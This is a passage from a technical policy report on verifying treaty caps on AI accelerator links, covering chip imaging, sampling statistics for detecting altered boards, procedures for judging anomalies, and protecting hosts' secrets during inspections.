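Inspectors could concentrate on the fuses, the logic that reads them, the circuits that turn the links on and the boot ROM. They don't need to check the arithmetic circuits that fill most of an accelerator. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest scanning only certain components, such as the chip's security module. If the relevant parts covered 2 square millimetres, scanning one layer would take about 12 days and produce some 1,800 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand.

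Some fuses leave a visible gap or scar when the maker sets them. Others, called antifuses, are set by breaking through an insulating film a few atoms thick, and the break is very hard to see. Passive voltage contrast can also help inspectors read antifuses. In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced that the security company IOActive had used it to recover data from the antifuses of a 40 nm microcontroller, although the method could not fully separate neighbouring rows of bits.

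A narrow search leaves most of the chip unexamined, and a dishonest maker would hide circuits there. A hidden trigger could be anywhere on the chip, as long as one wire connected it to the link controls. The block that inspectors examined might be a decoy. Baker and colleagues warn that a security module has to be a working part of the chip, and the same applies to a bank of fuses. An extra transmitter elsewhere could also bypass the capped links.

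Inspectors can reduce this risk by tracing every wire that enters the examined area. If the fuses connect directly to the switches that power the links, there may be few wires to trace. If a processor reads the fuses and then configures the links, inspectors also have to examine the processor and its firmware, and the search grows quickly. Treaty negotiators therefore have good reason to prefer caps that use a few fixed circuits in one place.

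### Speed and cost

Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, counting every step of manufacture, so even a narrow search could take a long time. Baker and colleagues propose doing the work in parallel in three ways:

- The laboratory takes many copies of the chip, stops at a different layer in each and images all the layers at once.
- It images the same layer of several copies at once, which it would need to do anyway to remove noise.
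- It divides each layer among many electron beams, or slices the chip and images the pieces together.

All three require more chips or more equipment. Microscopes with 61 or 91 beams are already on sale. Baker and colleagues also mention machines with 260,000 beams, but these draw patterns on photomasks and cannot image a chip, so they show only that engineers can control that many beams.

No public price list covers this work, so the table gives a rough estimate, based on the assumptions that an hour on the microscope costs $200 and that a thorough search covers 20 layers.

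| Examination | Time on one single-beam microscope | Cost of microscope time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole H100, one layer | 14 years | $24 million |
| 2 mm², one layer | 12 days | $60,000 |
| 2 mm², 20 layers | 8 months | $1.2 million |

If inspectors used a separate $30,000 chip for each of the 20 layers and ran 20 microscopes at once, the work would take 12 days instead of 8 months, and the chips would add $600,000 to the cost. Including staff, the first study of a new model might cost $2 million to $3 million. Later samples would be cheaper, perhaps $100,000 to $200,000 a chip, because inspectors could image one or two layers and compare them with the first study. The accelerators at a site with 2,000 of them are worth about $60 million, so inspectors could afford a narrow search but not a complete one.

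### X-rays that leave the layers in place

In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps while a detector records the patterns of scattered X-rays. A computer works out which structure would produce those patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image without removing any layers.

In 2017 Holler and colleagues imaged part of a 22 nm chip this way at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022). In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues reached about 4 nanometres on a commercial 7 nm chip and could make out individual transistors. Resolution is therefore no longer the main barrier to imaging a modern chip with X-rays.

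X-ray scanning at this resolution is too slow to cover a whole chip. Both groups scanned tiny pillars, and cutting these out ruined the chip even though the X-rays left the pillars intact. Aidukas and colleagues reported a speed of 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element is a 4-nanometre cube, scanning a patch 10 micrometres square and 5 micrometres deep would take six and a half days. Scanning an H100 to the same depth would take more than 100,000 years, and scanning only the 2 square millimetres around the cap would take about 350 years.

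Coarser scans are faster but still slow. *High-resolution three-dimensional imaging of topological textures in single-diamond networks* (2023) reports a single scan at 11.2 nanometres that took 35 hours at the same Swiss X-ray facility that Holler's group used. The sample was a synthetic crystal-like material, not a chip.

A variant called laminography tilts a flat sample in the beam, which avoids the need to cut out a pillar. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports using it on a 16 nm chip and reaching a resolution of 19 nanometres from 2,000 scans. The tilted view leaves gaps in the data, which make it harder to tell which layer a feature belongs to. The finest images covered a spot only about 40 micrometres across, and covering an H100 would take more than 600,000 such spots. The radiation needed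 for this level of detail would probably also ruin the transistors.

These experiments used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Laboratory instruments are more practical for inspectors, but their images are less sharp. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (2022) describes one that resolved features 160 nanometres wide in six layers of a chip. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) reports a later instrument that resolved about 80 nanometres. That resolution is enough to image the thick upper wiring of an AI accelerator but far too coarse for its transistors.

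The US intelligence research agency IARPA set a much higher goal for its RAVEN programme, which began in 2016. It wanted a tool that could image every layer of a square centimetre of a 10 nm chip in under 25 days. By the same kind of calculation, that would require more than 10,000 times the speed Aidukas and colleagues later achieved. No published result appears to have met the goal, though a classified one might have.

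### What one chip reveals about the others

Harack and colleagues say that no known non-destructive method can image all the transistors of a leading chip. The X-ray results support this, at least for a complete chip that has to work afterwards. But X-rays can already resolve such detail in small pieces of a chip, and Harack and colleagues' wording could lead readers to think otherwise.

They also argue that nobody can prove that two chips are identical. A state could take dozens of chips apart, find nothing and still not know whether the next one contains a back door. This is correct, and better microscopes would not change it, because inspectors never image the chips that stay in service.

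Inspectors do not need proof about every chip, because a factory prints thousands of them from the same photomasks. If the maker hid a circuit in the shared design, every chip has it, and a thorough examination of one chip could find it. To give the host altered chips and the inspectors clean ones, the maker would need at least one extra mask and a way to keep the two batches apart. Inspectors should therefore choose the chips themselves, from several production batches, after the chips have reached the host. They can then use statistics to decide how many to examine.

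Someone could also alter chips one at a time after manufacture, but they would have to open each package, which leaves marks that inspectors can look for on chips still in use. Power-network and backscattering measurements, if they work on accelerators, could add some evidence that an intact chip resembles the ones the laboratory examined.

The value of sampling depends on how many chips the host must alter to cheat. Harack and colleagues say random inspection can severely limit cheating that requires altering many devices, but cannot guard against cheating that requires altering only one. Sampling therefore works much better for caps on every accelerator than for a cap at the edge of a pod.

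### Matching the layout to the design

A chip that matches its layout file is safe only if the layout matches the design shown to inspectors. Engineers describe what a chip should do in a hardware description language, which resembles computer code. Software turns this description into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections), then turns the netlist into a layout. A colluding maker could show inspectors a clean description and manufacture chips from a different layout.

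Baker and colleagues break the check into parts. Inspectors confirm that the physical chip matches the claimed layout, and that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist with no extra analogue circuits. They also have to make sure the design itself contains no back door. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the source description as an unsolved research problem.

Inspectors can extract the circuit from the images, as companies do in patent disputes. Alternatively, they can rerun the maker's design software and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues point out that this software can give different results each time, and that running it for a modern design may take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

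Checking the maker's result would be easier than reproducing it. Chip designers already use programs that test whether a layout matches its netlist and whether a netlist behaves like the original description. These programs are meant to catch honest mistakes, so inspectors would need versions they trusted. The AI-assisted proofs that work for firmware could also help show that no sequence of inputs turns on a capped link. All of this seems manageable for a small block of fuses and link controls, but it would be a huge project for a whole accelerator.

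### Trade secrets and readiness

The maker has strong reasons to refuse. A layout file contains the results of years of engineering, and close images of the transistors reveal how the factory makes them. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from leading companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and from their governments, which would see losing these secrets as an economic and perhaps a military threat. In a treaty between rivals, the inspectors might come from the country that most wants to copy the chip.

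The objection is weaker for chips on general sale, because a rival can buy one and take it apart even without a treaty. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. The files needed to interpret the images are more sensitive than the images, since they would save a rival years of work.

Inspectors may not need the complete files. The red-team method checks whether all cells with the same label look the same, so it needs only the cells' outlines and a code for each type. Dorschel and colleagues found every planted change using the reduced, anonymised layouts that Puschner and colleagues had published. A maker could give treaty inspectors a similar file. Comparing chips against it would show whether the factory had followed the layout, but someone with access to the full design would still have to check what the circuits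 do.

The two sides could also compare the images on a jointly trusted computer, like the one proposed for firmware hashes, that reports only mismatches and never releases the images. The host would have to remove any stored secrets before handing over a chip. The agreement should also give the laboratory explicit legal permission, because Karadağ and colleagues found that unclear law on sharing chip images holds back even academic research. Partly because data was not shared, they could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, so inspectors should treat published success rates with caution.

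*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest is meant to be "treaty-grade" and to detect active deception. According to Ansari, it includes destructive tests of sampled hardware, and the paper judges such assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That judgement also covers continuous monitoring and surprise visits, so it does not show that taking chips apart is the infeasible part. Ansari rates physical inspection in general as ready to use, but that rating mostly reflects experience with site visits.

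### Putting the cap in an older chip

Harack and colleagues note that chips simple enough to verify after manufacture would probably perform worse than leading ones. Lower performance would be a serious drawback in an accelerator but would hardly matter in a limiter, which is meant to be slow. A limiter that passes 1 megabit a second could use a 65 or 90 nm chip of a few square millimetres, the kind on which the blue team found every planted change in under two days of microscope time. Its designers could leave out the lookalike cells, publish the whole design and make enough spares for both sides to destroy.

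Nobody appears to have built such a chip, and like any limiter it would not stop data from taking another route.

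## How many boards to inspect, and how to treat anomalies

Many of the checks described so far are too slow or costly to repeat on every board at a large site, so inspectors can test a random sample instead. The US export rule on chip testing doesn't specify a sample size, but inspectors can calculate one. It depends mainly on how many boards a host must alter to gain anything. Inspectors and the host also have to agree on what happens when a board fails a test, because some boards will fail even at an honest site.

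### The sampling formula

Suppose a site has N boards, the host has altered M of them, and inspectors test n boards chosen at random. Assume for now that the test always recognises an altered board. The inspectors then miss the violation only if their sample contains none of the M altered boards.

The first altered board escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the sample must come from the other N − 1 boards, so the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all M escape is the product

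P(miss) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − M + 1)).

These factors are almost equal, so the product is close to the middle factor raised to the power M:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/(N − (M − 1)/2))ᴹ.

If β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, solving for n gives

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/M)) × (N − (M − 1)/2).

The table applies this to 10,000 boards with β at 5%. The last column is for a test that recognises an altered board only half the time.

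| Altered boards | Sample with a perfect test | Sample with a test that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 14 | 28 |
| 200 | 148 | 295 |
| 72 | 406 | 812 |
| 16 | 1,707 | 3,410 |
| 5 | 4,507 | 9,010 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible |

The IAEA's formula omits the (M − 1)/2 term and gives 149 boards instead of 148, and 408 instead of 406. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation never saves the agency more than three samples.

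If the host alters a fixed share of its boards, the number inspectors need to test barely grows with the size of the site. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, calculates that detecting a 3% defect rate with 95% confidence takes a sample of 98 items from a stock of 10,000, and 99 from a stock of 10 million. But a host that wants a cluster of 72 accelerators has to alter 72 boards, however many it has. For the same confidence, inspectors would need to test about 80 boards at a site with 2,000, and about 4,070 at a site with 100,000. This is a reason for a treaty that exempts capped hardware from monitoring to limit how much of it each state may have.

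Doubling the sample makes up for a weak test only if the test's misses are random. A speed test will miss a dormant circuit on every board that has one, so testing more boards won't help find it. Inspectors should also be careful with yes-or-no tests such as seal checks. The IAEA notes that calculations often assume such tests make no mistakes, which is hard to accept given how easily people have defeated seals.

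### How many boards a violation needs

Where each accelerator has its own cap, removing one cap achieves nothing, because a fast link needs uncapped accelerators at both ends. Even a few dozen uncapped boards make a poor training cluster. DeepSeek's V3 run used 2,048 accelerators for 56 days. If training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, 200 of the same accelerators would need about 19 months, and 72 would need more than four years. Inspectors who tested 406 boards a year would have four chances to catch the 72-accelerator cluster before it finished, each with a 95% probability of success.

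This margin will shrink. Accelerators five times as fast would let 72 boards finish the same run in under a year. Shavit points out that samples must also grow as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Inspectors should therefore choose M by estimating the smallest cluster that would matter, and revise M regularly.

Sampling works badly when a violation needs only a few altered objects. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) studied how inspectors might find nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would give a 37% chance of finding at least one of five warheads, and a perfect test would raise that only to 41%. But testing a tenth of 10,000 boards would almost certainly expose a host that had altered 72 of them.

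Harack and colleagues raise an extreme case in which a single altered device inside a pod's security boundary gives an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. That case involves spying rather than evading a cap, but caps at the edge of a pod have a similar weakness. If 10,000 accelerators sit in pods of 128, the site has 79 pods. If each pod has one limiter, a host could join two pods by altering two limiters. Inspectors would have to test 61 of the 79 limiters to have a 95% chance of finding one of the two, so they might as well test them all. They can then use random sampling only for the accelerators behind the limiters.

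### Conditions for a fair draw

The formula assumes that the list of boards is complete and doesn't change after the inspectors draw their sample. According to Wendelberger, Los Alamos National Laboratory begins its own nuclear inventories by locking its accounting software so that nobody can record a transaction. A program then picks the items to measure and prints each one's location, identity and seal number. A host could similarly give the inspectors a signed list of every board and its position, including boards in repair or storage, and stop all movements until the inspectors finish.

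Neither side should be able to influence which boards are drawn for inspection. The host and the inspectors could each choose a secret random number and exchange hashes of them, which commits each side to its number without revealing it. They would then reveal the numbers, add them together and use the total to select boards from the list. Whoever reveals second knows the result early and could back out, so the treaty should treat backing out as a refusal of inspection. A random draw also protects the host, because the inspectors can't pick the machines that interest their intelligence services.

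The draw should cover many servers. Altered boards are likely to be next to each other, since they need fast links between them. Veterinary researchers have a similar problem with infected animals in the same herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that researchers compensate by multiplying the sample size by a "design effect",

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

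where b is the number of animals tested in each herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If a host alters all eight boards in a server or none of them, ρ is 1 and D is 8, so testing all eight reveals no more than testing one.

If 200 altered boards filled 25 of a site's 1,250 servers, testing every board in 19 random servers, 152 boards in all, would give inspectors only a 32% chance of finding an altered one. Testing one board in each of 140 servers would raise the chance to 95%, but inspectors would have to open and reseal 140 servers instead of 19.

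Inspectors should give short notice, so that the host can't restore or replace altered boards before they arrive. How short depends on how the cap is implemented. A host could reload firmware while the inspectors were passing through the front gate, but replacing 72 boards and forging their tags would take far longer.

Inspectors can also spread their work over several rounds. If they test 50 boards a month and the host has altered 72 of 10,000, each round has a 30% chance of catching at least one. The chance that k rounds all miss is 0.7ᵏ, so the chance of detection rises to about 51% after two rounds and 99% after twelve. Each round needs a new random sample, or the host will know which boards are safe to alter. Only rounds held while the boards are still altered count towards k. A rewired board stays rewired unless the host repairs it, but a host could load uncapped firmware for a 56-day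 run and then remove it, leaving inspectors only one or two monthly rounds to catch it.

### Cheap tests on many boards, costly tests on few

Destroying the sampled chips would cost $4.4 million for a sample of 148 and $12.2 million for a sample of 406, assuming $30,000 per accelerator. Laboratory work at $100,000 to $200,000 a chip would add $15 million to $30 million for the smaller sample and $41 million to $81 million for the larger one. The whole stock of 10,000 accelerators is worth about $300 million, so no host would accept these costs every year.

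The IAEA handles a similar problem by matching each test to a way of cheating. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency first sorts items into groups with similar properties. It then considers three ways a state could steal the same amount of nuclear material from a group: taking a lot from a few containers, less from more containers, or a tiny amount from a great many. A crude, cheap instrument can recognise an empty container, but inspectors must use it on many containers because few would be empty. Tiny losses show up only in precise measurements, but they would affect so many containers that a small sample is enough. The IAEA calls this a nested plan and designs it to need as few of the most precise measurements as possible.

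The same reasoning applies to accelerators. Rewiring each board is laborious, so a host would alter as few as possible, and inspectors need a test they can afford to use on hundreds of boards. If the maker hid a circuit in the silicon, thousands of chips would probably share it. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a small number of randomly chosen chips with their intended design. If half of a site's chips had the hidden circuit, a sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If a fifth had it, inspectors would need 14 chips for a similar chance, at a cost of about $2 million to $3 million including laboratory work.

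A plan for 10,000 boards might therefore check every seal, run speed tests and attestations on about 400 boards, X-ray about 150 of those and take 14 chips apart. If two independent tests can each catch the same violation, the chance that both miss it is the product of their individual chances, so a 20% chance and a 25% chance give 5%. But a seal check and a laboratory examination mostly look for different violations, so inspectors can't multiply the chances for every test in the plan.

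Destructive sampling has a further drawback at small sites. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives an example in which 37 items are drawn from 100 and all are sound. This result gives 90% confidence that at most five of the 100 are defective. If the test destroyed the 37, all five could be among the remaining 63, so the upper bound on the defect rate rises from 5% to 8%. The effect is negligible at a site with 10,000 boards.

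### How many inspectors

Shavit estimated the staff needed to check the world's AI chips for evidence of forbidden training runs. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ operations. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the estimate if they were as fast as the chips Shavit assumed.

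The number of samples needed depends heavily on the size of the training run. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 771 samples a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, takes 24,300. These figures assume that chips keep records of the models they train, which exempt military chips might not. But the arithmetic is similar for altered boards, since small violations are harder to find in both cases.

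A capped site would need few inspectors. Four rounds of 406 boards make 1,624 tests a year, which fewer than two inspectors could do at Shavit's rate of 1,000 each. If X-rays and wiring tests took a full day per board, the site would need seven or eight. Shavit's rate is most realistic if the host brings boards to a central place. Shavit notes that the host could remove storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which would also keep foreign inspectors out of its data centre.

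### How much detection is enough

A 95% chance of detection may be more than a treaty needs. A covert adversary, the kind of host that cheats only if it can expect to stay hidden, has to weigh the gain from cheating against the risk. In the simplest model, it cheats only if

G > p × L,

where G is the gain, p is the chance of being caught and L is the penalty.

Suppose a secret training run is worth $5 billion to a host, and exposure would cost it $20 billion in sanctions and lost chip imports. The host is better off complying if its chance of being caught is above 25%. If it needs 72 altered boards among 10,000, inspectors can reach that chance by testing 40 randomly chosen boards. If they would catch the host before the run finished, it would also lose the $5 billion gain, so a 20% chance would be enough to deter it.

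In the model, even certain detection will not deter a host that values the run at $30 billion, so inspecting more boards cannot help in that case. Nobody can reliably price a military advantage, and a government may underestimate its risk of exposure or doubt that other states will impose the penalty. Negotiators should therefore set the sample size well above the model's estimate.

Detection also has to lead to a finding. If the host can explain away half of the altered boards that inspectors discover, p falls by about half when inspectors expect to find only one. They would then have to test about 80 boards instead of 40 to restore the 25% chance in this example. A reliable procedure for judging anomalies can therefore help as much as doubling the number of boards tested.

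### False alarms

Suppose that inspectors check 10,000 seals in each round, and that 0.1% of untouched seals look broken because of heat, vibration or a bad photograph. An honest host would face about ten false alarms per round. The number would fall between 4 and 17 by chance in about 97% of rounds, and a round with no alarms would itself be suspicious. The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm rate of about 1% in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts. Applying that rate to each seal would produce about 100 false alarms per round.

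Inspectors should investigate every alarm and use the total only to notice trends. For disease testing in animals, Stevenson describes a method that accepts a herd if the number of positive tests does not exceed a cut-off. Under a treaty, a cut-off of ten alarms would let the host open several servers each round and blame the broken seals on chance. A second, independent test that wrongly fails 1% of sound boards would reduce false alarms from ten per round to one in every ten rounds.

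The parties would have to measure the false-alarm rate before relying on it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to monitor about 3,000 untouched seals without a false alarm. They could do this in ordinary commercial data centres before the treaty takes effect.

### From an alarm to a finding

A graded procedure could settle most alarms quickly and still reach a conclusion on the rest. The time limits here are only illustrations.

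1. A second inspector repeats the test with another instrument while the host's staff watch.
2. If the board fails again, both sides seal it in a container. The host has two days to produce the repair log and camera footage.
3. Inspectors use a different kind of test, such as comparing an X-ray and the chip's fingerprint with the baseline.
4. If the cause is still unclear, they test every board in the same server. They also draw a new sample from boards that share its production batch, its hall or the technician who last worked on it. The IAEA has a similar follow-up plan for cases in which its first sample contains a defect.
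5. A laboratory that both sides accept takes the board or seal apart.
6. Within 60 days of the alarm, a panel with members from both sides and a neutral chair declares a fault or a violation.

The last step needs rules for missing or ambiguous evidence, because otherwise the host could always blame an anomaly on a fault. If the host loses the footage or refuses access to the board, the panel should find a violation of procedure, even if nobody can prove that the board was altered. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation rules already allow inspectors to presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. If the host supplies everything and the cause remains unknown, the panel could record a fault but require the host to retire the board. Several unexplained faults in a year should automatically lead to a larger sample.

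A genuine fault should have a cause that engineers can reproduce. If a batch of seals cracks in the heat, for example, unused seals from the same batch should crack in an oven. The inspectors would then replace the batch everywhere.

### Boards that fail, are repaired or are replaced

Hardware failures cause far more irregularities than false alarms do. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a site with 10,000 replaces about ten a week. Harack and colleagues warn that AI chips fail too often for lost contact to be reliable evidence of tampering, and that inspectors need other information to interpret it. A failed board can't run a speed test or answer a fingerprint challenge, but inspectors can still check its external tag and X-ray it, which is another reason for the host to keep it.

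The most dangerous excuse is that a sampled board is unavailable. A sample sized for 95% detection contains only about three altered boards on average, whether inspectors draw 148 boards when 200 are altered in total or 406 when 72 are. A host that could report three boards as broken or in transit, and offer others in their place, would usually escape detection. Inspectors should therefore never accept a substitute. If the host can't produce a sampled board or its remains, inspectors should treat its absence as an anomaly and follow the graded procedure.

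Inspectors should sample replacement boards separately, because a repair gives the host its best opportunity to install an uncapped board. With 500 replacements a year, the host could bring in 72 uncapped boards within about eight weeks. If all 72 were among that year's replacements, testing 19 of the 500 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the whole site would take 406 tests for the same chance. The host could alter older boards instead, so inspectors would have to keep sampling those too. Testing every replacement before it enters service would be safer. At ten replacements a week and half a day per test, this would occupy one inspector full-time.

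## Keeping workloads and military secrets out of the inspectors' view

Inspectors take boards from machines that may have been working on military secrets minutes earlier. The host accepted a cap so that it would not have to reveal that work, and it will not let inspections reveal it either. But most of the precautions that protect the work also hide something inspectors would like to see.

| Possible leak | Countermeasure | Cost to the inspectors' confidence |
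|---|---|---|
| Data in the accelerator's memory | Overwrite the memory and cut the power | The restart erases evidence of which firmware was running |
| Data on drives and in error logs | Remove the drives and erase the logs | Inspectors lose records of link traffic and past faults |
| Model size or activity, inferred from layout and power | Stop the job, cover the racks and average any power readings | Inspectors cannot watch normal work or see all the cabling |
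| The site's location and purpose | Test boards in another building | Inspectors cannot search the site for undeclared links |
| The number of machines at each site | Give inspectors a coded list of all boards | Inspectors cannot compare a hall with a declared count |

### Data that survives a power cut

An accelerator's fast memory is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so a working chip refreshes it every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells keep their data much longer than that after the power goes off, up to several seconds according to *Dataplant* (2019). Cold slows the leak. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports that Halderman and colleagues, who first demonstrated that this leftover data is a security risk, cooled a DRAM chip to −50 °C with a can of compressed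 air, and it kept 99.9% of its data for minutes. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, only 0.13% of the bits had decayed, according to *SAT and Lattice Reduction for Integer Factorization* (2024).

These figures are for ordinary memory, and nobody appears to have published similar measurements for the stacked memory in accelerators. Inspectors could not quickly move stacked memory to another machine, because it shares a package with the processor. But *CODIC* (2021) describes a version of the attack in which the attacker leaves the memory in place and restarts the machine with a small program that reads whatever data remains. Inspectors who start a board with their own test software are in a good position to do this.

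The host can protect its secrets with little effort. At 3 terabytes a second, an H100 can overwrite its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 0.03 seconds. The host could then leave the board unpowered at room temperature for half an hour, in case the overwriting missed something. Half an hour is a guess, but an experiment on a few scrapped accelerators would show whether it is long enough. Encrypting the memory would also make leftover data unreadable if the chip discarded the key. *SeDA* (2025) proposes a way to encrypt memory on AI accelerators with less overhead, but its experiments used simulators.

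Flash memory and solid-state drives keep data for years without power, so the host should take the drives out. A board's own flash is harder to deal with because it typically stores the firmware that inspectors need to check, but the host could erase any logs there and leave the firmware intact.

An attestation report made after the board is cleared and restarted describes only the firmware loaded at that restart, so inspectors should request a report before the host stops the job. That report would contain no data from the job.

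### What the building reveals

The size of a pod limits the size of the model inside it. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of fast memory, enough for roughly 5 trillion weights at two bytes each. A host that has to declare the size of its pods reveals this limit, but it can still hide how much of the memory it uses.

Power readings reveal more, and Harack and colleagues note that a thousand readings a second can carry data out of an accelerator, even one using confidential computing. They consider this infeasible with aggregated readings, although these still show roughly how much computing the host is doing. The simplest way to protect workloads is to stop them in any area that inspectors enter. To hide a site's purpose, Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible.

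The number of machines is harder to protect because inspectors need a complete list before they can draw a fair sample. The host could give them a hash for each board, computed from its serial number and a secret random number. The random number would prevent inspectors from identifying boards by hashing every plausible serial number. The host would reveal the details only of the boards drawn, but the inspectors would still learn the total.

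The host should also leave the site out of those details. If the host named the site for each of 400 draws, inspectors could estimate every site's share of the boards to within about five percentage points. Inspectors who visit a hall could check that the list is complete by pointing to any board and asking the host to identify its entry.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose that inspectors want to test one accelerator from a closed hall. The procedure below is an illustration, since no treaty has one.

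1. The inspectors place a camera or an observer at each exit. Only then do the two sides draw the board's number at random. If they drew it earlier, the host could replace the board before anyone was watching.
2. The board produces an attestation report. The host then has 30 minutes to stop the job, overwrite the memory, remove the drives and cut the power.
3. The host's staff take out the board behind a screen. An inspector reads its tag through an opening before it leaves the slot and again when it emerges. To swap boards behind the screen, the host would have to forge or move the tag.
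4. A spare goes in, so the host loses little working time. It has already passed the same tests and has been waiting in a cupboard sealed by both sides. The inspector checks its tag too, because the host could otherwise use the inspection to install an uncapped board.
5. The board travels to a shared test room in an opaque case with one seal from each side. Each side checks its own seal on arrival.
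6. After the half-hour wait, the inspectors compare the board's fingerprint with the baseline, which should expose a swap that the tag and seals missed. They then measure its speed and examine its wiring. Someone from each side stays with the board throughout, and overnight it goes into a cupboard with two different locks.
7. The two sides return the board to service, keep it or destroy it.

The third step is probably the weakest, because the host controls the space behind the screen and has had plenty of time to practise on spare boards. A transparent screen with only the neighbouring racks covered would be safer, but the host would have to accept it.

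After testing, a board goes back in a sealed case, and an inspector reads its tag once it is in its slot. The host may worry that the inspectors have hidden something in the board. If the host takes it to a private laboratory to check, the board has left joint custody and should go through the tests again as a replacement. A cautious host could instead use tested boards only for unclassified work.

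Boards that fail a test, or that the two sides want as reference samples, stay in the shared room under both sides' seals. If a laboratory is going to take a chip apart, the host cannot erase the secrets in its fuses, so the host should cancel any keys stored there beforehand and watch the remains being destroyed.

The shared room is necessary because taking turns to test the hardware does not work well. Harack and colleagues note that if either side tests hardware in its own closed facility, the other may reasonably suspect it of altering the hardware. They propose a jointly secured "hardware verification facility" instead. They also describe a possible way to take turns, in which a random number generator sets the order of testing and the testing phase has no fixed length. Neither side can then be sure that it has the last turn, so any alteration risks discovery in the next test. However,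 this method requires quick, cheap tests.

### Instruments that both sides distrust

The host fears that an inspector's measuring instrument will record secrets, and the inspectors fear that a host's instrument will give false results. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) distinguishes certification, in which the host establishes that an instrument does not reveal secrets, from authentication, in which the inspectors establish that its results are genuine.

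Ordinary testing is not enough to authenticate an instrument. Tolk warns that a hidden switch can make it work correctly during tests and give altered results in use. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the physicist Alexander Glaser explains that a host that owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". To make such tampering harder, Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously. Inspectors could buy oscilloscopes and network testers this way, since both are on general sale.

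Nuclear researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. Most of their designs use an information barrier, which measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) describes how, between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for ways to verify classified plutonium and uranium from warheads.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the system that the project's experts specified. Its detectors would determine whether an object contained plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold, but inspectors would see only a yes or no.

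The computers would have no hard drives. They would run software from read-only memory and keep secret data only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone broke into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power.

The system also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified material and see the raw data. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating the mode, so it could not be rigged to falsify results in only one of them. An instrument for testing accelerators could work the same way. Inspectors would check it in open mode on their own boards before using it on the host's.

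Secrecy made the equipment hard to repair. Langner and colleagues report that both American prototypes had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available. They suggest giving the host a private display of error codes. The initiative ended before anyone used such a system for real inspections, though scientists demonstrated a later prototype in 2009.

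Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that it produced two instruments, one to recognise cobalt-60, which stood in for weapon material, and one to measure the plutonium ratio. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams. Kütt and Glaser conclude that thirty years of research had not produced a system that satisfied both a host with classified objects and inspectors who needed high confidence in the result.

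Accelerators should be easier than warheads to inspect without revealing secrets. A warhead's radiation is itself secret and can't be turned off for an inspection, but the host can erase an accelerator's workload beforehand. Many boards are also commercial products whose design a rival can study anyway, so inspectors may not need an information barrier for those once the workload is erased. They would need one for a custom military board, where the instrument could report only whether the board's links were below the cap or whether its wiring matched a reference sample.

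### Choosing between identical instruments

Both sides want to be the last to examine an instrument before its use, but only one can be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the visit and at least one other to take home and study, even if that means destroying it. The remaining copies are stored under joint seal as spares. The two sides test the chosen instrument together before using it.

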